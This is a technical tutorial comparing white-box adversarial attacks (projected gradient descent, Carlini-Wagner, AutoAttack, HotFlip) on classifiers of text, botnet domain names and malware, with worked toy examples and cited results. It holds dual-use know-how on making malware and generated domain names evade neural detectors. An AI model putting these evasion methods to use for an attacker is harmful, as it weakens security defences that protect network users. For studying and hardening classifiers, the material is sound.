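# White-box attacks on classifiers of symbolic inputs: projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner and HotFlip compared

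## Classifiers that read symbols, and what it means to attack one

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, a review as positive or negative, or a domain name as malicious or benign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the network puts it in the wrong class. Usually the altered input must also stay close to the original. In an example from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a news classifier labelled a report about the 100th birthday of Soweto as "World" with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of the word "mood" to a capital P made the same network label the report as science and technology with 95% confidence.

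Research on adversarial examples developed around images, as Ebrahimi observes in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*. An image is a grid of brightness values, each of which can change by a tiny amount. The parts of a symbolic input come from a finite set, such as the characters of a domain name, the words of a review, the bytes of a program, or the presence or absence of each edge in a graph. An attacker can replace one letter with another but cannot change a letter slightly. Two of the best-known attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, come from work on images and make many small adjustments to an input. HotFlip comes from work on text and replaces whole characters. All three start from the same calculation inside the classifier.

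### From symbols to a score

A symbol enters the network as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that symbol and a 0 for every other symbol in the alphabet. In a three-letter alphabet, a is (1,0,0), b is (0,1,0) and c is (0,0,1). A text of m symbols becomes a matrix S with m such rows. The network then looks up each symbol's embedding, which is a vector of numbers. If the embeddings are the rows of a matrix E, the lookup is the matrix product Z = SE, because multiplying a one-hot row by E picks out one row of E. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses this notation. The size of E varies widely between models. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes a detector that reads raw program files and maps each of the 256 possible bytes to 8 numbers. BERT-tiny, a small language model, has embeddings for 30,522 tokens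 (words and pieces of words).

The remaining layers turn Z into one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(ℓ_k) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ_j) over all classes j, where ℓ_k is the logit of class k. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, J = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class y. It is close to 0 when p_y is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. Training changes the weights to lower this loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

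Consider a toy detector of malicious names, small enough to work by hand. Its alphabet has three letters with two-dimensional embeddings:

a = (0,0), b = (1,0), c = (0,1)

The score of a name is 0.4 minus the sum of its letters' first coordinates, and a positive score means "malicious". The name "aa" scores 0.4 − 0 − 0 = 0.4, so the detector flags it. The name "ba" scores 0.4 − 1 − 0 = −0.6 and passes. The score corresponds to the "malicious" logit minus the "benign" one. The second coordinate does not affect the score, so the letters a and c have the same effect even though their embeddings differ.

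Real detectors of this kind look for botnets, which are groups of infected computers controlled by one operator. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024) explains that the malware on each computer generates a huge number of domain names by a pseudo-random rule. The operator, who knows the rule, registers a few of those names in advance, and the infected computers try names until they reach a registered one. A detector that recognises generated names in network traffic can expose the infection and cut the connection.

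### Why no valid symbol lies a small step away

Everything after the lookup is ordinary arithmetic on real numbers, so we can calculate how fast the loss changes when one entry of Z changes slightly. Together, these rates form the gradient of J with respect to Z. Backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes this gradient in a single backward pass. A small change δ to the embeddings changes the loss by roughly the dot product of the gradient and δ. With an image, an attacker can use the gradient directly to nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

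With symbols, a small nudge does not produce another valid input. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, pointed out that one-hot vectors allow no infinitesimal change. They perturbed the embeddings instead, while noting that a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word. Replacing one symbol with another turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart. The distances between embeddings vary, but embeddings are still a finite number of points in a continuous space, and an arbitrary point in that space will almost never be one of them. In the toy detector, the embeddings of a and b are 1 apart, and the point (0.1, 0) is not the embedding of any letter.

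*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gaps between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, defining the distance between two tokens as their difference in the coordinate where they differ most. The closest pair in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The perturbations studied in the paper measure 0.001 to 0.002, or about 3 to 7% of the smallest distance between two tokens. A guarantee that the model behaves well under perturbations of that size therefore does not cover replacing one token with another.

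Papers differ somewhat on whether a gradient with respect to the symbols themselves exists. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* and Drichel and colleagues treat the embedding layer as non-differentiable, since it is a lookup table, and take the gradient at Z. Ebrahimi and colleagues take it with respect to the one-hot vectors. The difference is mostly in whether the same information is written as one number per embedding coordinate or one number per candidate symbol. If the entries of S may be any real numbers, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to S as the gradient with respect to Z times the transpose of E. Its entry for symbol k at position i is the dot product of k's embedding with the gradient with respect to Z at that position.

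Either way, an attacker who uses it to judge a replacement is extrapolating from the starting point to a point some distance away. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out that this assumes that the loss is close to linear around the input and that everything else in the input stays fixed. They think that neither assumption probably holds in most cases, but add that the search usually finds a successful example anyway.

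Attackers have dealt with the gap in three ways. An embedding-space attack moves the embeddings freely, even to vectors that match no symbol. To get a usable input, the attacker must then turn those vectors back into valid symbols, a step called discretisation. A discrete attack, such as HotFlip, considers only valid changes. A relaxed attack assigns a probability to each possible change, optimises those probabilities by gradient, and then uses them to select actual changes.

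### What the attacker knows, and how much may change

PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HotFlip are all white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition, but none of the three attacks needs it. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. White-box access is a strong assumption, usually made to test a system against the worst case. Drichel and colleagues assume an attacker who can read everything but change only the input. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

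The attacker also needs a limit, or the problem becomes trivial in many settings: anyone can get a review classified as negative by writing a different review. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the limit as a set of allowed perturbations. The attack is then the problem of finding, within that set, the change δ that makes the loss on x + δ as large as possible. The size of the set is the perturbation budget. For continuous inputs it is normally a maximum distance, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances in common use:

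- L0 counts the coordinates that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- L-infinity is the largest difference in any single coordinate.

A change of (0.3, 0, 0.4) has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.5 and an L-infinity size of 0.4. An L-infinity budget limits how much each coordinate can change but allows all of them to change at once. An L2 budget allows one large change or many small ones.

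None of these transfers directly to text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or two sentences. One obstacle is length, since L2 and similar distances compare vectors with the same number of entries, while an attacker may insert or delete characters. The standard solution is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-symbol replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one string into the other. The words "stone" and "tones" differ at all five positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because deleting the first "s" and adding one at the end turns "stone" into "tones".

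If the attacker may only replace symbols, the number of edits can be written as a distance between vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write it as the sum, over positions, of the L-infinity distance between the old and new one-hot vectors, which is 1 where the symbol changed and 0 where it did not. Papers on text often call this sum an L0 distance, although it counts changed positions rather than changed coordinates, and each replacement changes two coordinates of a one-hot vector. Carlini and Wagner likewise count each changed pixel of a colour image once, however many of its three colour values change.

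A limit on the number of edits differs from a limit on embedding distance. Replacing one symbol may be a short move in embedding space or a very long one, depending on the two symbols. An L2 budget large enough to move one symbol's embedding to that of its neighbour is also large enough to shift every embedding in the text slightly, without any of them reaching the embedding of another symbol.

Some attacks need no limit on how far the input can be changed. Such a limit is meant to keep a human from noticing the change, and people do not normally read the domain names that infected computers look up. Drichel and colleagues therefore impose no similarity limit. They warn that a limit could mislead the defender, because a detector that resists small perturbations might still fail against the same attack with a larger bound.

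### Measuring success, and training against attacks

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. For security detectors, the false-negative rate is often more useful. This is the share of malicious inputs that the detector passes as benign, which a botnet operator wants to increase. The two rates can differ slightly because the false-negative rate includes inputs that the detector would have missed without any attack. If a detector already misses 2% of malicious names, the false-negative rate will be 2% even when an attack has no effect.

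Adversarial training is the main defence. The developer attacks the model during training, adds the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats this as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two opposing optimisations. The attacker alters each input within the allowed set to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses the weights that minimise the average of these maximised losses. A classifier trained this way is a hardened classifier. For symbolic inputs, the developer can train on either perturbed embeddings or real altered texts. Miyato and colleagues trained on perturbed embeddings to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They expressly did not offer this as a defence, since an outside attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

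A classifier that resists one attack may not resist others. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) hardened a small sentiment classifier against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. The classifier's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy under a word-swapping version of HotFlip fell from 64.57% to 55.75%. Part of that fall probably reflects a general loss of accuracy, because accuracy on unaltered sentences also dropped, from 77.30% to 61.85%. A developer who had tested only against TextFooler would have seen only the improvement. A held-out attack test guards against this by using an attack that the developer left out of training.

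### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues describe every attack on a text model as a combination of four parts, and the description fits attacks on other symbolic inputs equally well.

1. The goal says which outputs count as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class and a targeted attack demands a particular one. With only two classes, as in the toy detector, they are the same.
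2. The allowed changes are the moves open to the attacker, such as replacing a character with any other, swapping a word for a listed synonym, or adding an edge to a graph.
3. The search method decides which of those moves to try and in what order.
4. The constraints are conditions on the finished input. A domain name may contain only letters, digits and hyphens, with no hyphen at either end. A reworded review may have to keep its meaning.

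The search method tends to get the attention because a text usually has far too many altered versions to try in turn. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T+1)^W − 1 altered versions. Twenty words with ten substitutes each give more than 10^20.

But the permitted word swaps and constraints can affect an attack's success more than the search procedure does. Yoo and colleagues ran ten search procedures against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, under three sets of permitted swaps and constraints. A greedy search, which repeatedly makes the best single swap, succeeded on 39.5% of reviews when the substitutes came from a space of word embeddings, 63.2% when they came from the lexical database WordNet, and 93.2% when they came from HowNet, another database. In the word-embedding setting, the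 ten procedures' success rates ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%. The success rate thus varied by more than 50 percentage points across the sets of swaps and constraints, and by about 17 across the search procedures.

These were black-box searches, but the same confusion can arise between gradient-based attacks. An embedding-space attack followed by discretisation may change every character of a name, while HotFlip stops after a set number of flips. A difference in their success rates then reflects how many characters each attack may change as well as how it searches.

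## Attacking the embeddings and rounding back to symbols

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both try to fool a classifier of symbols by changing Z, the matrix of input embeddings. In the domain-name detector that Drichel and colleagues attacked, a name fills 63 positions and each embedding has 128 coordinates, so Z consists of 8,064 real numbers. The methods for finding a Z that fools the detector are almost unchanged from work on images. Converting Z back to valid symbols is harder, and this step affects PGD and Carlini-Wagner very differently.

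### Projected gradient descent

PGD takes a fixed budget ε and looks for the change δ within that budget that gives the highest loss. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random δ inside the budget.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at Z + δ, and take a step of size α uphill. Under an L-infinity budget, add α · sign(g), which moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, up or down. Under an L2 budget, add α · g/‖g‖₂, which moves the coordinates with steep gradients further than the others.
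3. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest change that does not. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Mądry and colleagues describe the L-infinity version. Croce and Hein (2020) give the general form in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

The two step rules differ because their budgets measure the size of a change differently. For a small step s, the loss rises by roughly g · s. If no coordinate of s may exceed α in size, the loss rises most when every coordinate moves by the full α in the direction that increases the loss, which is what the sign rule does. If the straight-line length of s may not exceed α, the loss rises most when s points along g.

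Both projections can be computed directly, without a search. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (Grezes, 2023) describes the L-infinity projection as clipping, which sets any coordinate of the change δ above ε to ε and any below −ε to −ε. For L2, the attacker shrinks the whole change by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, if the change is (0.3, 0.4) and the budget ε is 0.25, clipping gives (0.25, 0.25). The L2 length of the change is 0.5, so the L2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2), which keeps its direction.

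The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks, and a climb from one point finds only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Restarts still made the attack slightly stronger. Their hardened handwritten-digit classifier was 93.2% accurate against 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% accurate against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

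An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), amounts to a single step of the L-infinity version. It adds ε · sign(g) to the original input. Several early attacks on text and malware used it.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner start from the opposite end. They fix the result, a chosen class t, and look for the smallest change that produces it. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(Z + δ), where f = max( max over i ≠ t of ℓ_i − ℓ_t, −κ )

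and ℓ_i is the logit of class i. (In their paper the input is an image, not a matrix of embeddings.) The inner part of f is the margin by which the strongest other class beats the target. It is positive while the attack is failing and negative once it has succeeded. For a detector with two classes and "benign" as the target, it is simply the "malicious" logit minus the "benign" one.

The confidence parameter κ sets a floor on f. With κ = 0, f stops decreasing once the two logits are equal, so the attack stops at the boundary between the classes. With κ = 5, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by 5.

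The constant c sets the weight of the margin relative to the distance. If c is too small, staying near the original minimizes the objective, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the margin dominates the first steps, and the change ends up larger than necessary. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In each round, they run up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

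They chose the margin between logits after comparing seven candidates for f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst. Croce and Hein show why it can fail. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1) ∇ℓ_y + Σ p_i ∇ℓ_i, summed over the classes i other than y.

When the classifier gives the true class y a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, so all the gradient terms nearly vanish. A computer may round them to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single constant c suits both. The margin does not have this problem because the logits change almost linearly between the two points.

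The Carlini-Wagner margin can also be used as the loss in PGD. Mądry and colleagues use "CW" to mean this version, which has a fixed budget and does not look for the smallest change. On their digit classifier it was slightly weaker than PGD with cross-entropy, leaving accuracy at 94.0% compared with 93.2%. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 image classifiers hardened against L-infinity attacks. Under the PGD settings that most often worked best, the margin loss was stronger on average, reducing accuracy to 50.42% compared with 54.84% for cross-entropy. Under L2 budgets the choice of loss made little difference.

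The full Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD have different aims, whatever the loss. PGD doesn't penalize distance within its budget, so it usually ends near the budget's limit. Carlini-Wagner penalizes any distance and stops once it reaches the required margin. This is an advantage for images, since a smaller change is harder to see.

Rounding can weaken an attack even on images. A stored pixel has only 256 possible brightness values, so Carlini and Wagner round their result to the nearest ones. They note that rounding rarely matters for FGSM when it changes pixels by 10%, but that their own changes are so small that rounding can undo part of the effect. When it does, they repair the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. Neighbouring brightness values are only 1/255 of the full range apart, whereas symbols are usually much further apart relative to the changes an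 attack makes.

### AutoAttack

PGD's results depend on its step size and its loss, and a poor choice can make a weak classifier look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that users don't have to choose either one. It runs four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They begin with steps of 2ε and check progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for a small change, much as Carlini-Wagner does. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack.

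Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers on defences. In all but two cases, accuracy under the attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%.

One of the two PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant makes no difference. A detector with two classes has no third logit, so Drichel and colleagues use a version adapted for binary classifiers, which they abbreviate to BAT.

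### Rounding to the nearest symbol

All of these attacks return a vector v for each position. The most direct way back to a symbol is to choose, at each position separately, the one whose embedding is nearest to v. "Nearest" depends on the distance. L2 and L-infinity have the same meaning here as in a budget. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. The three can disagree completely. Suppose that an attack returns v = (3, 3) and that the alphabet consists of the letters p, q and r:

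| Letter | Embedding | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| q | (3, 1.8) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| r | (2, 4) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

L2 rounding gives q, L-infinity rounding gives r and cosine rounding gives p.

For L2 we can work out exactly when rounding changes a letter. Suppose that a position held the symbol a, that the attack moved its embedding by δ, and that d is the vector from a's embedding to b's. The moved point is closer to b than to a when ‖δ − d‖² < ‖δ‖², which simplifies to

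δ · d > ½ ‖d‖².

For v to round to b, the part of the change that points towards b must cover more than half the distance to b. A change shorter than half the distance to the nearest other symbol therefore always rounds back to the original, however strongly it affects the classifier's score. The attack uses the gradient to choose v, but rounding picks the closest symbol, whether or not the classifier treats that symbol like v.

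### Earlier attacks on text and malware

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) addresses this problem in an early attack on a film-review classifier by substituting only real words. For a chosen word, the attack computes the gradient with respect to the word's embedding and keeps only the sign of each component. It then subtracts the original embedding from that of each word in the dictionary and picks the word whose difference has signs that best match the gradient's. This method uses the gradient to choose a direction but ignores the distance between the two embeddings.

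*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) traces nearest-neighbour rounding in text to Gong and colleagues (2018). It criticises the method for treating every word as equally vulnerable and replacing them all, which produces incoherent text. *TextBugger* (2018) uses two such attacks as baselines. One perturbs the embeddings with FGSM and the other with DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary. Both then search for the nearest words.

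Changing fewer words is a simple way to avoid incoherent text. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reconstructs adversarial text by replacing only the word with the largest perturbation. In one example, changing "this" to "that" turned a negative prediction into a positive one. In *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) use a cruder baseline that applies FGSM to one randomly chosen word and takes the closest embedding. They doubt the whole approach because rounding back to real words can land far from the point where the attacker computed the gradient.

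Malware gives an attacker more freedom, since nobody has to read the result and the objection about word salad does not apply. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, attacked a detector that reads raw program files. They added a block of 500 to 999 random bytes in a part of the file that never runs, so they could change every byte in it without breaking the program. They then applied FGSM repeatedly to the embeddings of only those bytes until the detector classified the file as benign, and finally rounded each vector to the nearest byte. About 99% of the files evaded detection.

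Other malware detectors read a vector of zeros and ones, each recording whether a program contains some element, so rounding means turning a fraction back into 0 or 1. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) adapts a multi-step version of FGSM in two ways, one with deterministic rounding and one with randomised rounding. The attack may only turn zeros into ones, because removing an element could break the malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) defines the two methods: deterministic rounding uses a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, while randomised rounding turns a value of 0.7 into 1 with a probability of 70%.

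### The toy detector under each attack

The reader can follow both attacks by hand on the toy detector. As before, a = (0,0), b = (1,0) and c = (0,1), and the score is 0.4 minus the sum of the first coordinates. The attacker starts from "aa", and changing either letter to b would be enough to make the score negative.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the first coordinates of the two letters after an attack. With κ = 0, Carlini-Wagner minimises

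x₁² + x₂² + c · max(0.4 − x₁ − x₂, 0).

The second coordinates stay at 0. As long as the score is positive, setting the derivatives to zero gives x₁ = x₂ = c/2. With c = 0.2, each letter moves by 0.1 and the score is 0.2, so the attack fails. With c = 0.4, each letter moves by 0.2, the score reaches 0 and the altered embeddings pass. Raising c further changes nothing, since f is already at its minimum.

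The total change has an L2 length of √0.08, or about 0.28. Moving only one letter could also bring the score to 0, but that would take a change of length 0.4, so the attack moves both letters equally. Each letter is now at (0.2, 0), which is 0.2 from a and 0.8 from b. Both round back to a, which gives the original "aa".

PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.6 ends at a different point. The loss rises with the first coordinate of each letter's embedding, so every step increases both coordinates until they reach 0.6. Without a random start, both embeddings end at (0.6, 0), which is 0.4 from b and 0.6 from a, so the name rounds to "bb", with a score of −1.6. A random start may leave the second coordinates anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, because their gradient is zero. The name still rounds to "bb", since b is the nearest letter for any second coordinate below 0.6. The attack succeeds, but it changes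 two letters when changing one would have been enough.

With an L2 budget of 0.6, the attack fails. PGD divides the budget equally, so each letter moves by about 0.42. The altered embeddings score −0.45, well inside "benign", but both letters round back to a. Applying the same budget to one letter would have moved it past the halfway point at 0.5 and produced "ba", which the detector classifies as benign. PGD needs an L2 budget above √0.5, or about 0.71, to change the rounded text, and both letters then change at once.

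Raising the confidence κ can make Carlini-Wagner succeed. The attack then continues until the score is −κ, which moves each letter by (0.4 + κ)/2. With κ = 0.5, each letter moves by 0.45 and the name is still "aa". With κ = 0.7, each moves by 0.55 and the name becomes "bb". The name changes when κ exceeds 0.6.

The required confidence grows with the length of the name. If the name has n letters, all of them a, then each moves by (0.4 + κ)/n, and rounding changes them only when κ exceeds n/2 − 0.4. For ten letters, κ must exceed 4.6, although changing one letter to b would still suffice. The L2 budget that PGD needs also grows, to more than √n/2, or about 1.58 for ten letters. An L-infinity budget just above 0.5 works at any length, because it applies to each coordinate separately. In real detectors, by contrast, some positions have steeper gradients than others and cross the halfway point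 first, so an attack can change only some of the letters.

The rounding method also matters. Since only the first coordinate separates a from b, we can treat it as a binary feature and round it at random, so that a value of 0.2 becomes b with a probability of 20%. At least one of the two letters then changes with a probability of 1 − 0.8², or 36%, so even the smallest Carlini-Wagner change would succeed that often.

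Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found a gap of this sort in a real Android malware detector with no defences. Carlini-Wagner succeeded 49.45% of the time with the better of the two older rounding methods, and 100% of the time with Prioritized Binary Rounding, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed. Carlini-Wagner evidently found changes with enough information to fool the detector every time, but the older methods lost much of that information.

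### Producing valid domain names

A domain name must satisfy registration rules as well as fool the detector, and nearest-symbol rounding does not enforce those rules. The part of the name that Drichel and colleagues attack can have at most 63 characters. The detector always reads 63 positions, and a special padding symbol fills any that remain after the end of the name. Padding has an embedding like any other symbol, and the attacks alter all 63 positions, so plain rounding can put padding in the middle of a name or a letter after its end.

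Their solution is to fix the length first and then restrict which symbols each position may take. For a name of length ℓ:

- The first and last characters may be neither padding nor a hyphen.
- The characters in between may not be padding.
- Every position after ℓ must be padding.
- The third and fourth characters may not both be hyphens, because that pattern is reserved for names in non-Latin scripts and other encoded names. If both round to a hyphen, the one closer to the hyphen's embedding keeps it and the other takes its second-closest character.

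The attacker then rounds the vector at each position to the nearest allowed symbol. This yields a valid name whatever vectors the attack returns, but the attacker still has to choose ℓ.

Drichel and colleagues test two rules. The first, length cutoff, ends the name just before the first position whose nearest symbol is padding, or at 63 characters if there is no such position. The name always has at least seven characters, because shorter names are often already taken. They estimate the risk of a name being taken from the 160.8 million names registered under .com, which would use up 6.6% of the possible six-character names if they all had six characters, but at most 0.2% of the seven-character names if they all had seven.

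The cutoff discards everything the attack did beyond the first padding symbol. The second rule, length brute force, avoids this by rounding the vectors to a valid name at each of the 57 lengths from 7 to 63. It then runs the detector on all 57 names and keeps the one with the highest loss. One of these is the name the cutoff would have produced. With two classes, a higher loss always means a lower probability of "malicious", so brute force succeeds whenever the cutoff does.

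For example, ignoring the minimum length of seven, suppose that plain rounding of eight positions gives "q7-~x~~~", where ~ is padding. The cutoff sets the length to 3. Because the name may not end in a hyphen, the third position takes the nearest letter or digit, and the x is dropped. Brute force also tries a length of 5. The hyphen is then legal, the fourth position takes its nearest symbol other than padding, and the x is kept.

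Drichel and colleagues combine three distances with two length rules to get six ways of rounding, and test each with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and their version of AutoAttack. L-infinity budgets range from 0.01 to 1, and L2 budgets from 0.5 to √(63 × 128), or about 90, which is the L2 norm of a change of 1 in every coordinate. The largest budgets are effectively no limit. Carlini-Wagner has no budget, so they vary κ from 0 to 100. PGD and Carlini-Wagner both run for 50 steps. The original Carlini-Wagner experiments used 10,000, so 50 may be too few for the attack to find the smallest possible change.

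The toy detector's problem also occurs on a larger scale. Under the cutoff rule, Carlini-Wagner hardly alters the names. Even in its strongest setting, the rounded names averaged at most 0.63 edits from the originals, and the detector still caught most of them. PGD with an L-infinity budget, rounded by the same rule, averaged 12.7 to 14.5 edits. Drichel and colleagues attribute the difference to Carlini-Wagner's penalty on distance, which PGD lacks.

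Under brute force, the average for Carlini-Wagner rises to between 16 and 36 edits, and nearly all of the names evade detection with L2 or cosine rounding. Much of that change may not come from the attack. When the rule tries a length longer than the original name, it must fill the extra positions with real characters, even if the attack barely changed them. Each of those positions takes the symbol closest to padding, which under L2 was the letter "i" in three of the five detectors that the team trained. Brute force can therefore add a row of i's to a name after a negligible perturbation, so Carlini-Wagner's success rate under this rule reflects the search over lengths as well as the attack.

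## HotFlip: using gradients to choose symbol changes

HotFlip works with actual symbols throughout, so it needs no rounding. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the loss, makes the replacement with the highest estimate, and repeats until the classifier misclassifies the input or the budget runs out.

### Estimating the gain from a flip

Suppose that position i holds the symbol a and the attacker is considering b. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent this flip as a direction in the one-hot matrix S, with −1 in a's place in row i, +1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of the loss estimates how much the loss will change:

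gain(i, a → b) = ∂J/∂S_ib − ∂J/∂S_ia

One forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier give every entry of the gradient, so the attacker can score each flip with a single subtraction. In the detector that Drichel and colleagues attacked, a name has 63 positions, each holding one of 38 possible symbols (26 letters, ten digits, the hyphen and padding). There are 63 × 37 = 2,331 possible flips, and measuring their exact effects would take a forward pass for each.

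We can also write the gain in terms of embeddings. The one-hot gradient's entry for symbol k is e_k · g, where e_k is the embedding of k and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. Subtracting the entry for a from the entry for b gives

gain(i, a → b) = (e_b − e_a) · g.

HotFlip thus uses the same gradient as PGD, but only to compare moves that end exactly on another symbol's embedding.

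Later work often uses the embedding form. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) applies it to find triggers, short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. The method averages g over a batch of inputs, then computes one dot product for each token in the vocabulary. PGD converged more slowly on the same task. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) uses the same method of choosing tokens as the 2019 paper, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still includes the 2019 method among its baselines.

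If the loss for the toy detector is minus the score, its gradient with respect to each letter's embedding is (1, 0). Starting from "aa", the estimated gain is (1,0) · (1,0) = 1 for a flip to b and (0,1) · (1,0) = 0 for a flip to c. HotFlip therefore changes one letter to b, the score falls to −0.6, and the attack stops after one flip.

The estimate is exact here because the score is linear. If the loss is the cross-entropy, the estimated gain of b is about 0.40, but the loss rises by about 0.52. HotFlip still chooses correctly because it only needs to rank the flips correctly. In a real classifier, the ranking can also be wrong.

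### Insertions and deletions

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a series of flips. Their classifier gives each word a fixed number of character positions and fills the unused ones with padding. For example, with five positions and ~ for padding, "cat" is written "cat~~". Inserting an h after the c gives "chat~", which takes three flips: a becomes h, t becomes a, and the first padding symbol becomes t. The estimated gain of the insertion is the sum of the gains of these flips, all read from the same gradient. Deletions work the same way, except that characters shift left. Deleting the c from "cat~~" gives "at~~~", which also takes three flips. Ebrahimi's dissertation adds swaps of two neighbouring characters, which always take two flips.

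A long chain of flips could score higher than a short one merely because its gain sums more terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the length of the direction vector, which is √(2N) for N flips because the vector has 2N entries of +1 or −1. The dissertation reports that such normalisation had little effect.

An insertion counts as one edit in edit distance, but HotFlip's gradient estimate of its effect extrapolates over every position that shifts. In a news text, the shifting stops at the end of the word. A domain name is one unbroken string, so an insertion near the start would shift almost all of it, and the estimate would probably be much less accurate.

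Ebrahimi et al. tested flips, insertions and deletions separately on news items of up to 25 words. Flips fooled the classifier on 99.39% of the items it had classified correctly, using 3.64 changes on average. Insertions succeeded on 82.92% with 3.95 changes, and deletions on 79.26% with 4.69. Deletions may have done worse than flips because the attacker has no new character to choose, but that wouldn't explain the lower rate for insertions, which offer about as much choice as flips.

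### Searching over several flips

One flip is often not enough, and there are too many combinations of flips to try them all. With L positions, |V| symbols and r flips, Ebrahimi gives the number of combinations as C(L, r) · |V|^r, where C(L, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the L positions. For five flips in a 63-position name, this is about 560 trillion.

The cheapest alternative is to compute the gradient once and make the r best flips together, which Ebrahimi calls a one-shot attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues use it to produce examples quickly for adversarial training. A greedy search computes a new gradient after each flip. It can miss a pair of flips that work well together if neither looks best alone. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the b most promising texts at each stage, where b is called the beam width:

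1. Run the classifier forwards and backwards on each text in the beam. At the start, the beam contains only the original.
2. Read off the estimated gain of every possible flip of every text.
3. Make the b flips with the highest scores. The resulting texts form the new beam.
4. Stop if one of them fools the classifier. Otherwise repeat, up to r flips.

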